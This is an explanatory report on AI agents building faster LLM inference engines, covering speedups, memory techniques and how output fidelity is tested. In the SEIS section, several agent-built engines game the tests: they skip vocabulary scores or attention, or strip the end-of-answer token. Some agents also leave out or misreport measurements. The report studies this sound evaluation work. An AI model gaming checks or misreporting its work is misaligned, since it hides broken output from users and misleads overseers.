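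Agents first considered the technique in session 5, but the first working versions came in sessions 14 and 16, in two different chains. Mistakes in the reports caused some of the delay. Several agents wrote that the engine's interface did not allow more than one token per pass, and agents in later sessions repeated the claim. Agents in two chains compared each guess with the wrong position in the text, so they estimated about 1.0 token per pass instead of the correct 2.30 and gave up. Another agent measured 2.07 but left the number out of its report.

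Sharing work between chains helped correct such mistakes. Once one chain in a group of three had a working version, the other two adopted it in the session after their next exchange, and both ended up faster than the chain that had built it. One of them, which had earlier judged the idea not worthwhile, produced the best engine of the experiment by combining the other chain's rule for when to speculate with its own faster kernels.

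On the maths questions, speculative decoding increased speed by only 6%, but by 24% when the researchers forced every answer to continue to 256 tokens. Fixed output lengths also inflate the 6.28× speedup that the best engine reached on the development workloads. On two of these nine workloads, the model repeated itself so often that simple guessing gave 4.21 tokens per pass, compared with 1.94 on the other seven. The 3.27× speedup measured on answers of natural length is a better estimate of what a user would notice.

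### Engines built for one purpose

SEIS beat production engines on a task those engines were not designed for. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately targets such tasks by building a new engine for a particular model, type of GPU and workload. The user supplies the weights, a slow but correct implementation, an accuracy test and a speed test. One agent plans the work and keeps a list of open problems. Others write the code, check its accuracy and measure its speed, each starting with a fresh context. They can consult a library of 82 reference files on serving techniques, drawn largely from existing engines.

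| Model and task | Hardware | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary requests | H100 | vLLM | About equal |
| Qwen3.5-397B, long chats | Four AMD MI300As | SGLang, after equal agent time | 1.37× |
| Qwen3-32B, code editing | H100 | vLLM with a draft model | 2.0× |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B, long shared prompt | L4 | vLLM | 3.45× |
| Moonshine, live speech recognition | L4 | vLLM with a plugin | 1.69× |
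| Llama-3.1-8B, structured data (JSON) | MacBook | Apple's mlx_lm | 2.6× |
| Show-o2, image generation | MacBook | Plain PyTorch | 6.27× |

The largest speedup is relative to plain PyTorch, because no serving engine supported Show-o2. On the most common kind of task, for which engineers have spent years tuning vLLM, the agents needed 60 rounds and 25 hours just to match it.

In the code-editing task, the specialised engine outperforms a general one by using a prediction of the answer that comes with each request. The prediction is the old file, most of which the edit leaves unchanged. The engine checks it 16 tokens at a time. This is speculative decoding with guesses that are usually right and take no computation to generate. vLLM, a general engine, has no way to accept such a prediction.

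Olmo-Hybrid-7B shows how a general design can fit a particular workload badly. Every request starts with the same 32,768 tokens, followed by 128 of its own. Some of the model's layers keep a running state instead of a KV cache, so the engine has to save that state exactly where the shared tokens end. vLLM can save a copy every 80 tokens, which fills the memory with unneeded copies, or save only at the end of the whole prompt, after the tokens that differ between requests. vLLM therefore reprocessed the shared tokens for every request, while the agents' engine saved the state where those tokens end.

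The Qwen3.5-397B result matters most for large services. The model is more than 600 times the size of the one in SEIS, and the new engine handled 96 chat sessions at once. The engine started as a simple PyTorch program producing 12.8 tokens per second and reached 2,242 after 105 hours. Kamahori and colleagues first found that it was 2.33 times as fast as a version of SGLang that agents had adapted to the AMD hardware and tuned. They then gave the agents the full 105 hours to improve SGLang, which reached 1,637 tokens per second. The new engine was 1.37 times as fast as this improved version. At list prices, the two runs cost about $3,300 and $2,700.

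Agents seem to make large changes more easily in an engine they wrote themselves. In a similar comparison on older AMD GPUs, Claude Opus 5.5 built an engine for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 1,375 tokens per second, compared with 815 for the version of SGLang it had improved. In the new engine, a checking pass for speculative decoding took 1.25 times as long as an ordinary pass, and the technique raised throughput by about 40%. In SGLang, the checking pass took 2.6 times as long, so there was no gain. SGLang divides memory, kernels and scheduling into separate parts that have to work for many models, and speculative decoding for this model required changes to several of them. There was only one run of each kind, however, and a better agent or an SGLang expert might have been able to make those changes.

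vLLM already supported Olmo-Hybrid, and agents that started from its code matched the performance of the engine built from scratch in about half the time.

### When the traffic changes

A specialised engine can be fast because it is designed for a fixed workload. Kamahori and colleagues tested their finished engines on different traffic. The Llama engine stayed within 4% of vLLM's performance, but some of the others did much worse.

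| Engine and change | Result |
|---|---|
| Code editing, four requests at once | 0.71× the speed of vLLM with a draft model |
| Code editing, no prediction supplied | 0.31× |
| Olmo-Hybrid, shared prompt half as long | 0.65× the speed of vLLM |
| Olmo-Hybrid, answers twice as long | Ran out of cache space |
| Olmo-Hybrid, eight requests instead of 20 | Stopped responding |

The last failure happened because the engine waits for a full batch of 20 requests. vLLM completed every request in all of these tests. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's engines in SEIS had a milder version of the same problem. It ran 2.39 times as fast as the original on the development workloads but only 0.77 times as fast on new ones, because longer inputs did not fit the GPU sequences it had recorded.

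An operator could send unusual requests to a general engine, but would then have to maintain two engines. When a company using vLLM wants to run a new model, it can often rely on vLLM's developers to add support for it. A company with its own engine has to add that support itself, or pay agents to do it. Kamahori and colleagues did not measure how hard their engines are to maintain.

The MetaInfer system avoids this problem by having agents adapt existing engines. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (Chen, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it got newly released models to run on hardware that lacked features the models rely on. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash stores numbers in an 8-bit format that NVIDIA's A800 cannot multiply directly. An existing version of the code converted whole arrays to a larger format before multiplying them and ran out of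 memory. MetaInfer's agent wrote a kernel that converts one small block at a time and uses it immediately.

The agent also reduced the time per output token on 42 of 45 workloads, by 6.7% on average. The time to first token improved on only three workloads and rose 4.8% on average. On a Chinese accelerator, the Hygon K100AI, the agent cut the time per token for a very long prompt from 113 to 43 milliseconds. That 2.65× speedup is relative to the agent's first working version, and the first token still took 140 seconds. MetaInfer's main contribution is to make a model usable on hardware a company already owns, and its speedups over existing code are small.

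### Eight hours to build a profitable server

ServerBench tests whether agents can build a specialised server for more realistic traffic. Zhong and colleagues gave 11 agent models three tasks, each with a different model to serve on one or two L40 GPUs. The agent starts with a minimal working server and has eight hours and no internet access. It can rewrite any part of the server and decides how many user sessions to accept at once.

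The workload comes from recorded coding-agent sessions. The researchers replaced the private text but kept the length of each request, the parts that requests share, and the points where a session splits into several subagents. Each new request waits for the answers it depends on, so a slow server receives fewer requests in the same time. A server can reuse a lot of earlier computation because each turn adds to the session's existing context.

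The score is the value of the tokens that arrive on time, divided by the cost of the GPUs. If request *i* has *xᵢ* input tokens and *yᵢ* output tokens, its value is

$$v_i = \frac{p_{\text{in}}x_i + p_{\text{out}}y_i}{10^6},$$

where *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are prices per million tokens. The score for a test lasting *W* seconds on *d* GPUs, each costing *r* dollars per hour, is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i q_i v_i}{d\,r\,W/3600}.$$

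Here *qᵢ* is 1 if the request meets the limits on both time to first token and time per output token, and 0 otherwise. A server that delivers $3.65 worth of tokens on time and uses $0.83 worth of GPU time scores 4.40. The score isn't a profit margin, because it leaves out the cost of developing the server and counts reused input at full price, though many providers discount it.

The researchers based the time limits on SGLang's performance with its recommended settings for each model. They used SGLang and vLLM as baselines.

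| Agent | Gemma E4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.47 | 4.40 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.97 | 4.34 | 2.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.75 | 3.18 | 1.48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.59 | 2.84 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Best baseline | 0.61 | 1.62 | 1.47 |

The best agent scored 4.87 times the strongest baseline on Gemma, 2.71 times on the 9B model and 1.80 times on the 27B model. Only the top three agents beat the baseline on every task. Of the 33 combinations of agent and task, 22 produced a server that passed the researchers' checks, and 13 of those beat the baseline. The five agents missing from the table, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accounted for 15 of the combinations and passed the checks in four.

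### Choosing how many sessions to serve

Accepting more sessions increases a server's output but makes more of its answers late. On the 9B model, Claude Sonnet 5.5's server produced tokens worth 6.42 times its GPU cost, more than Claude Opus 5.5's 5.56. Only 68% of Sonnet's value arrived on time, compared with 79% of Opus's, so Opus scored slightly higher. Opus had tried 20 sessions, but too many answers were late, so it went back to 16.

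The successful agents made the server faster before they accepted more work. On Gemma, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to four sessions while it rewrote the engine, then raised the number as it made further improvements, and submitted its server with 32. When the researchers ran the same server with two sessions, its score fell from 2.97 to 1.30. On the 9B model, Claude Opus 5 instead went from four sessions to two and then to one because its answers came too late. That reduced the waiting but left the server with little work to earn money from.

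Agents that did well also tested their server on the full workload early. Those that scored at least twice the baseline got their first usable result after a median of 54 minutes, compared with almost three hours for those that scored below it. Early testing may have helped, or more capable agents may have built a working server sooner.

A test on the wrong kind of text can hide a useful optimisation. On Gemma, Claude Opus 5 tried the same kind of speculative decoding as in SEIS, but tested it on random text. Random text has few repeated phrases to guess from, so the agent saw no benefit and left the technique out. Claude Opus 5.5 also saw no benefit at first, but then tested the technique on 60 answers from the actual workload. The server accepted 2.09 to 2.34 tokens per pass, and the agent adopted the technique.

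In a small follow-up experiment, Zhong and colleagues restarted Claude Opus 5 twice from the same point, for two hours each time, and gave it measurements from real answers in only one run. In that run the agent adopted speculative decoding, and its server scored 13% and 31% higher than the other run's server on two new samples of the workload. The agent could evidently build the feature once it had better data.

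Realistic tests can still mislead if they are too short. In one run on the 27B model, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the number of sessions to 16 and scored 2.99 in a 15-minute test. The same server scored 0.48 in the final half-hour test, which used different sessions. The agent's test had started with unusually little work. The 2.64 in the table comes from another submission, which used eight sessions. The researchers allowed a second run after a clear failure and reported the better result, so the table may overstate what a company should expect from a single attempt.

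### How much agents have improved since the spring

In April, about half the agents in *InferenceBench* failed to beat vLLM's default settings. ServerBench differs from InferenceBench in several ways that affect the result, so it does not prove that agents have since overtaken the production engines.

| | *InferenceBench* | ServerBench |
|---|---|---|
| Newest agents | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol |
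| Time | Two hours | Eight hours |
| Starting point | Empty folder | Minimal working server |
| Workload | Separate requests, fixed load | Linked requests, load chosen by the agent |
| Strongest baseline | Automated search through engine settings | vLLM or SGLang with fixed settings |

The baseline may matter most, because ServerBench has no automated search like the one that beat every agent in *InferenceBench*. Zhong and colleagues also chose the number of sessions for their baselines using the total value of all tokens, including late ones, while the agents could choose the number that gave the best final score. A program that spent eight hours tuning vLLM's settings and load might close part of the gap.

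Comparing agents within ServerBench avoids most of these problems, since they all had the same tasks, time and baselines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.1 to 4.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5, depending on the task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as GPT-6 Sol. Each score comes from one submission, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the newer version did better in all six comparisons. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol scored below the baseline on the two Qwen models, much as the agents in *InferenceBench* often did.

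How people organise the agents' work can matter as much as which model they use. When Kamahori and colleagues had GPT-5.5 build the Llama engine as a single agent, the engine reached only 617 tokens per second after 35 hours. The agent kept skipping its own accuracy and speed tests and spent its time on small adjustments. With separate agents for planning, coding and checking, the same model reached about 10,000 tokens per second in 25 hours, equal to vLLM. Without the library of serving techniques, the system stopped at 1,100. Some of the poor results from the spring may therefore be due more to how the agents worked than to the limits of the models.

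## Reducing memory use

An engine that needs less memory can handle longer conversations or more users at once. A server can stop if it runs out of memory, as one of VibeServe's engines did when answers were twice as long as expected. Most experiments score coding agents on speed, so there is much less evidence about how well agents save memory.

### What fills the GPU

An inference server uses GPU memory for weights, the KV cache and temporary buffers. The weights take up the same space however many people use the server. The cache grows with every token of every active conversation. Temporary buffers hold short-lived results, such as one layer's output before the next layer reads it.

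For each token, every layer stores a key and a value, which the model divides among several KV heads. The cache therefore needs

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b,$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of KV heads, *d* the count of numbers each head stores for a key or a value (the head dimension), and *b* the bytes per number. The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value.

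Qwen3-0.6B, the model in SEIS, has 28 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, its KV cache takes 2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens therefore needs 3.8 GB of cache, while the weights need about 1.2 GB. Llama-3.1-8B has 13 times as many parameters but needs only 14% more cache per token, so a model's parameter count is a poor guide to the size of its cache.

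Temporary buffers can also be large. To choose the next token, Qwen3-0.6B computes a score for each of the 151,936 entries in its vocabulary. If an engine stored these scores as 4-byte numbers for every position in an 8,192-token prompt, they would take up 5 GB. The engine needs only the scores for the last position, which take up 0.6 MB.

### What the code can change

The table compares each technique with a simple engine that uses 16-bit numbers.

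| Technique | What it saves | What it costs | Can outputs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised weights | About half the weight memory at 8 bits, three-quarters at 4 bits | Converting numbers, if the GPU cannot multiply the smaller format directly | Yes |
| Quantised KV cache | About half the cache at 8 bits | Converting numbers when writing and reading | Yes |
| Paging | Space reserved for tokens that never arrive | Looking up where each block is, and more complicated kernels | Only through rounding |
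| Reusing shared prefixes | Duplicate caches, and the computation to fill them | Memory for old prefixes that may not come up again | Only through rounding |
| Moving state to host memory | GPU memory held by idle conversations | Transfer time and memory on the CPU side | No |
| Freeing buffers earlier | Peak memory during a forward pass | Sometimes extra computation or kernel launches | Only through rounding |

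The entries in the last column are for correct code. Even correct code may produce slightly different results if a kernel adds the same numbers in a different order, because of rounding, and this occasionally changes which token is generated.

The best technique depends on what fills the memory. The agents in SEIS stored weights as 8-bit integers to make decoding faster. On Qwen3-0.6B this saves at most 0.6 GB, enough for about 5,200 more tokens of cache, while an 8-bit cache would save almost 38 GB across 20 full-length conversations. Kimi K2.5 has 560 GB of weights, so quantising them matters far more than quantising the cache unless the server has very many users.

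Paging helps because an engine can't know in advance how long an answer will be. Without paging, an engine might reserve 3.8 GB for a request that could reach 32,768 tokens. If the request ends after 2,000 tokens, it has used only 229 MB, and 94% of the reservation was wasted. With vLLM's 16-token blocks, the waste is at most the space for 15 tokens, or 1.7 MB.

Reusing prefixes saves the most memory when many requests start the same way. If 100 conversations begin with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions, separate copies of that part of the cache take up 115 GB, which is more memory than an H100 has. A single shared copy takes up 1.15 GB. The engine needs a policy for how long to keep that copy, because memory holding old prefixes is unavailable to active requests.

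Host memory (the CPU's memory) is much larger than GPU memory, but the GPU takes longer to access it. Over a 50 GB per second link, a 3.8 GB cache takes about 75 milliseconds to transfer. That delay is small if a coding agent's session has been waiting a minute for a test to finish, but it would be far too long for a conversation that is generating tokens, because every new token requires the cache again.

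Zhong and colleagues found that every agent-built server they audited in ServerBench reused computation between turns. Higher-scoring servers were also more likely to move state to host memory, although the comparison can't show how much this contributed to their scores. Agents could not save memory by reducing the model's precision, because ServerBench forbids it. Code that moves and restores state is easy to get wrong. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 found that its Gemma server was reading cache slots it had never filled.

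A program can often use smaller temporary buffers by processing its data one block at a time. One task in *Substrate-Aware AI Agents* (2026) is to sum all the distances between 8,000 points with a limit of 128 MB of memory. Storing the full table of distances would take 256 MB. A program that computes 500 rows at a time, adds them to the total and reuses the space needs a buffer of only 16 MB. MetaInfer's agent used the same approach to run DeepSeek V4 Flash on the A800.

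### How saved memory becomes speed

If memory is what limits the batch, freeing some of it lets the engine share each read of the weights among more requests.

The hypothetical server from the beginning takes 10 milliseconds to read its weights and 0.25 milliseconds more for each request. Suppose its memory has room for eight requests, and an engineer makes room for 16.

| Change | Requests | Time per pass | Tokens per second, all users |
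|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 ms | 667 |
| Remove temporary buffers | 16 | 14 ms | 1,143 |
| Halve the KV cache | 16 | 12 ms | 1,333 |

Removing buffers makes room for more requests but doesn't make each one faster to process. Halving the cache also halves the bytes the GPU reads for each request. The last row is based on the assumptions that reading the cache takes up all of the 0.25 milliseconds and that converting the numbers takes no time, so a real server would gain less.

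Freeing memory doesn't help if no requests are waiting, and it can make the service worse if an operator fills the space with more sessions. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried 20 sessions on the 9B model in ServerBench, only 64% of the tokens' value arrived on time.

Some ways of saving memory slow down every request. A server may have to convert quantised numbers, wait for a transfer or recompute a cache it has thrown away. If the batch was already large enough, these methods slow the server down for little benefit. An operator therefore has to test memory savings at the load the server will actually have.

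### Benchmarks that score memory

There is little direct evidence that agents can reduce an inference server's memory use. None of the serving experiments described so far scores memory use. The closest result is the mixed one for GPT-5.5's single kernels in *KernelBench-Verified*.

Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, measured memory on 102 tasks from the Python libraries pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. Like GSO, the benchmark starts from improvements that human developers made. It records peak memory as well as time-weighted memory use, which is the average over a run:

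$$\bar{m} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \max\left(0,\ m(t)-m_{\text{base}}\right)dt.$$

Here *m*(*t*) is the memory in use at time *t*, *m*<sub>base</sub> is the memory in use before the task starts, and *T* is the running time. A program that uses an extra 1 GB for nine seconds and 5 GB for one second averages 1.4 GB but needs a machine with 5 GB free.

Each agent had up to 50 steps and could not see the performance tests. The table shows the share of tasks with an improvement large enough to distinguish from noise.

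| Author of the patch | Faster | Lower peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.7% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 17.6% | None |
| Human experts | 93.1% | 70.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced peak memory on two tasks, by an average factor of 9.6. The experts' average factor was 171, but this is an arithmetic mean, so a few very large savings can dominate it. The share of tasks with any improvement is more informative, and by that measure the agents were much further behind the experts on memory than on speed.

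These results may not apply to current agents working on inference engines. All three models are from early 2026 or before, and later models have made large gains on speed benchmarks. The tasks also involve Python data libraries, where savings often come from avoiding a copy of a large array. An engineer working on a GPU server also has to manage the KV cache and kernel buffers.

More recently, *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 models on the running time, energy use and peak memory of small programs they wrote in seven languages. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other beat by a statistically significant margin on any of the three measures. But most of the benchmark consists of 99 LeetCode problems chosen because their solutions differ in running time, so many may leave little room to save memory. The models were also writing new programs, which is easier than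 finding wasted memory in a large engine.

Sarıkayak and colleagues note that GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency score only time. There is a practical reason to do the same for inference servers. When vLLM starts, it normally reserves a fixed share of the GPU's memory, about 90% by default, and its cache takes whatever part of that share the weights and buffers don't use. If an agent shrinks the weights, a memory monitor still shows about 90% in use, and the saving appears only as extra cache space. A throughput test with many long requests can detect this saving, but SEIS's test mostly cannot because it runs one request at a time.

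### Cache code that agents wrote

Another way to shrink the KV cache is eviction, which means deleting the entries for tokens that seem unimportant. This can change the model's answers because it can no longer look up those tokens. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to find a better rule for choosing what to delete. In the search, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model edited a short Python program.

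The final rule gives each token *t* the score

$$s(t) = 0.55\,r(t) + 0.30\,n(t) + 0.15\,h(t).$$

Here *r* is the attention the token receives from the last 32 positions in the prompt, *n* is the average attention its neighbourhood receives, and *h* is the most attention the token receives from any one KV head. The engine averages the scores over chunks of 20 tokens and keeps the chunks with the highest averages.

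The researchers tested the rule on RULER, a set of tasks such as finding facts hidden in a long text. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096 tokens of context. The cache sizes follow from the formula for bytes per token.

| Share of cache deleted | Cache left | Score with the new rule | Best score with an older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 537 MB | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| 50% | 268 MB | 95.4 | 95.4 or less |
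| 75% | 134 MB | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| 88% | 64 MB | 84.6 | 69.2 |

Deleting three-quarters of the cache lowered scores by less than two points on these tasks. The engine deletes entries only after prefill, so it still needs room for the full cache of each new prompt. The rule did worse on questions about long documents. With 83% of the cache deleted, it scored 0.187, compared with 0.264 for an older rule. Each question has four choices, so guessing would score about 0.25, and neither rule preserved much of the model's ability to answer them.

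The researchers deserve most of the credit for the new rule. The search got stuck several times, so they reviewed 17 possible signals and gave it a new starting program, which already scored about 91.2 with 83% of the cache deleted. The search then adjusted the three weights and added about 0.2 points. Four runs of 500 rounds from the original starting point never found this kind of rule, although a stronger model might have done better. In another run, a candidate scored well by keeping the whole cache, so Poudel and colleagues added a check on how much of the cache each program kept.

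Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it for each new token, so it reduces memory traffic without freeing memory. In one version, block top-*k*, the engine stores the average key for every block of tokens. It compares each new token with these averages and reads only the blocks that match best. With 16-token blocks, the averages make the cache about 3% larger.

Paging makes such methods hard to program because a conversation's blocks are scattered across memory. *Vortex* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one method to SGLang took about 2,000 lines of code. The paper's system, also called Vortex, lets an agent write the method in a few lines as if the cache were one continuous array, then translates it for the paged cache. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each wrote 20 methods, and all 60 ran without human repairs. The best were two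 to three times as fast as full attention at similar accuracy.

In a longer experiment, Claude Code spent 18 hours improving sparse attention for Qwen3-1.7B. It reached 11,894 tokens per second, compared with 3,437 for full attention, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition hardly changed (38.96 compared with 38.54). The agent settled on the existing block top-*k* method and gained speed by tuning details such as the block size and which layers to skip. It had also used AIME 2024 to choose between versions, so accuracy on other problems could be lower. When the researchers applied block top-*k* to a model with 229 billion parameters, the speedup was at most 1.37×, because reading weights and communicating between GPUs took more of the time.

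### A 397-billion-parameter model on a laptop

*Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes a much larger reduction in working memory. Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B on a MacBook with 48 GB of memory, although the model takes up 209 GB on disk, or 120 GB in a more heavily quantised version. His program keeps most of the weights on the laptop's solid-state drive and reads them as needed. This is practical because the model is a mixture of experts, and each layer normally uses only 10 of its 512 experts for each token (*Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro*, 2026).

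Woods took the idea from a 2023 Apple paper and had Claude Opus 4.6 develop it in Claude Code. gu-log (2026), a blog that retells his posts, reports 90 experiments in about 24 hours and a program that occupied 5.5 GB of memory. The 5.5 GB figure may be too low, since operating systems usually keep recently read files in spare memory without counting them as part of the program.

Some of the saving came from changing the model's computation. According to *Your SSD Is the New GPU*, Woods's program uses four experts per token instead of 10, so it reads less from the drive. The 2-bit version produces 5.7 tokens per second but makes mistakes in structured data such as JSON. The 4-bit version handles JSON correctly at 4.4 tokens per second. The article suggests that a good 30-billion-parameter model might be more useful for practical work, since it would fit in memory and run at about 25 tokens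 per second.

Other people soon tried the approach on different machines. Willison reports that one person ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on a Mac with 128 GB of memory at about 1.7 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes almost five minutes.

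## Checking that the faster code still runs the same model

Requiring faster inference code to produce exactly the same output as before would reject many good optimisations, because a faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded. Engineers therefore accept small differences and have to decide how large a difference to allow. In SEIS, more than half of the engines that agents built passed tests that allowed small differences, even though these engines skipped part of the model's computation or did clearly worse on a task.

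### Why the numbers rarely match exactly

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the steps:

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

In exact arithmetic both would be 1. Kernels rarely lose a whole result like this, but each entry in a matrix product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, and the tile size affects the order in which the GPU adds them. The original engine's output also contains rounding errors, so a different number isn't necessarily less accurate.

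A tiny rounding difference can still change the text. Suppose the engine always picks the most probable token, and two tokens have probabilities of 40.01% and 39.99%. Rounding can reverse their order, and every later token depends on that choice. One engine may write "The total is 12" and the other "In total, there are 12", so comparing the answers word for word would make a correct engine look broken.

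Exact equality is still a good test for changes that involve no arithmetic. If an engine moves part of the KV cache to the CPU's memory and back, every bit should be the same afterwards, and any difference is a bug.

### Comparing predictions

Tests of a single kernel usually allow a tolerance. If the old kernel returns *y* and the new one returns *y*′, the test accepts the new value when

$$|y' - y| \le \varepsilon_{\text{abs}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\,|y|,$$

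where the engineer chooses the two small numbers ε. This works badly when the correct values are themselves small. If they are all around 0.001 and ε<sub>abs</sub> is 0.01, a kernel that returns nothing but zeros will pass. The test also covers only the inputs that the engineer tried.

To test a whole engine, engineers can give the old and new versions the same text and compare their predictions for the next token at every position. Because the text is fixed, a different prediction at one position doesn't change the input at later ones. The simplest comparison is how often the two versions rank the same token first. If they agree at 99% of positions and the disagreements are independent, an answer of 175 tokens (about the average for the maths questions in SEIS) stays identical only 17% of the time. Many of the changed answers may be just as good, so this measure doesn't show how many are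 wrong.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original engine gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the new one gives it *qᵢ*, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The following example has a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Engine | Token A | Token B | Token C | Same top token as the original? | KL divergence |
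|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 45% | 5% | – | – |
| New engine 1 | 47% | 48% | 5% | No | 0.002 |
| New engine 2 | 90% | 5% | 5% | Yes | 0.69 |

Engine 1 fails the top-token test because of a harmless change. Engine 2 passes it, but a user who samples from the probabilities would now see token B one time in 20 instead of almost half the time.

Xu and colleagues used both measures in SEIS. An engine could go on to the next session only if its mean KL divergence from the original was at most 0.05 and its top token matched the original's in at least 90% of positions (the paper's appendix gives 88%). Its perplexity also had to stay within 5% of the original's. Perplexity measures how well an engine predicts a text, using only the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in that text.

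These limits stopped some bad changes, including one agent's attempt to store the weights in 4 bits, which failed the top-token test. But tests based on averages can miss rare, serious errors. Suppose the original engine gives one token a probability of 100% at every position. A new engine does the same at 99 positions out of 100, but at the other it gives the right token only a 1% chance. The mean KL divergence is 0.046, perplexity rises by 4.7%, and the top tokens agree 99% of the time. The new engine would pass all three tests, even if the token it got wrong were always a digit in someone's account number.

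The tests also covered only ordinary decoding, one token at a time. The best SEIS engine sometimes checks eight or sixteen positions in one pass, so Xu and colleagues tested that code separately on 464 predictions. The engine's top token matched the original's at 98% to 99% of positions, and the mean KL divergence was below 0.002. The best engine was much closer to the original than the rules required.

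### Testing the model on tasks

Users care more about correct answers than about small changes in probability, so engineers also compare accuracy on real tasks. These comparisons can reveal serious damage that a speed test misses. For example, one vLLM patch in ISO-Bench reduced a model's maths accuracy to zero. Detecting moderate damage takes many questions.

Zhong and colleagues asked each ServerBench server 20 questions. A server passed if it got at most two fewer right than a plain implementation of the same model. If the plain version got 16 right, a server would need 14, and a faulty server with a true accuracy of 60% would still pass about a quarter of the time. The test was meant to detect large losses of accuracy and shortcuts that avoid running the model, and ServerBench had other checks.

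Xu and colleagues used 660 maths questions for their final comparison. The best engine scored about one percentage point higher than the original, but even with this many questions, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to +3.0 points.

A larger problem is that a task tests only the abilities it requires. In the second SEIS task, the model had to find a requested access code among four hidden in a long text. The original engine got 88% of these questions right, but one of Claude Opus 5's final engines and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's each got only about 59%.

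| Final engine | Speedup during development | Change on maths | Change on retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, best engine | 6.28× | +1.1 points | −0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5, failed retrieval | 2.88× | +0.9 points | −28.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, failed retrieval | 2.14× | −2.4 points | −29.6 points |

Both engines had passed the limits on perplexity, KL divergence and top-token agreement. Their maths scores also stayed within the three-point margin that Xu and colleagues used as a warning sign. Prompt length may explain part of the loss. Speed tests during development used prompts of at most 1,024 tokens, while the retrieval task used prompts of up to 2,133. An error that appears only in longer texts could therefore go unnoticed during development.

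The retrieval test came after the agents had finished, so its results couldn't stop an engine from being passed on. After each session, the agents learned whether their engine had passed a separate maths test, but an engine that failed could still be passed on.

### What the SEIS tests left out

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's engines also saved time by not computing output scores for 59,872 of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary (39%). Its maths accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, because the test questions were in English and the answers were numbers. It might have failed badly if asked to write in another language.

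Xu and colleagues found this by reading the code. They call it reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. Nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's 12 final engines restricted the vocabulary. A tenth skipped the attention computation in one layer at certain text lengths, and the other two lost more than four points on maths. The audit and the two tasks revealed a problem in only one of Claude's 12 engines, the one that failed retrieval.

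The experiment covered one kind of task, the two models used different scaffolds, and some chains shared code, so the results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is generally more likely to cheat. All three engines in one group skipped at least 49,152 tokens, which suggests the agents copied the shortcut from one another.

Xu and colleagues had to repair their tests several times:

- An early version asked multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the answers. One engine matched the original on every question but did worse when it had to write its answers. The probabilities came from prefill, so the test never ran the decoding code that the agent had changed. The researchers switched to tasks that require written answers.
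- The speed test made every answer the same length and ignored the token that marks the end of an answer. One agent removed that token from the engine's output, and the model then kept writing until it reached the length limit. The researchers added short prompts on which the engine has to stop by itself. In the main experiment, this check rejected the results of 14 sessions.
- One engine reused information about a request to save preparation time, but sometimes kept using it after a new request had arrived. Repeating the same prompt caused no trouble, while a series of different prompts could make the engine hang. The researchers added varied prompts to the speed test that agents could run. In a later run, an agent hit the same fault through this test and fixed it.

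In the last case, the agent needed only better feedback to repair its own code. People still had to discover what the tests were missing, and they made all the revisions to the tests.

### Bugs that need more than one request

An engine can compute every token correctly and still fail as a server. SEIS handled one request at a time, so its tests couldn't reveal how requests affect one another. ServerBench replayed long coding sessions with many requests, and 11 of its 33 combinations of agent and task failed the final checks.

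One failure came from a rule about when a request may start, which Qwen3.8-Max had tightened so that new prompts wouldn't slow down answers already in progress. Under the new rule, prompts within a certain range of lengths could never start, even after other requests had finished. The agent had tried a short prompt and a replay in which 11 requests completed, but neither exposed the fault. In the final evaluation, a 315,000-token prompt fell within that range and the server stopped making progress.

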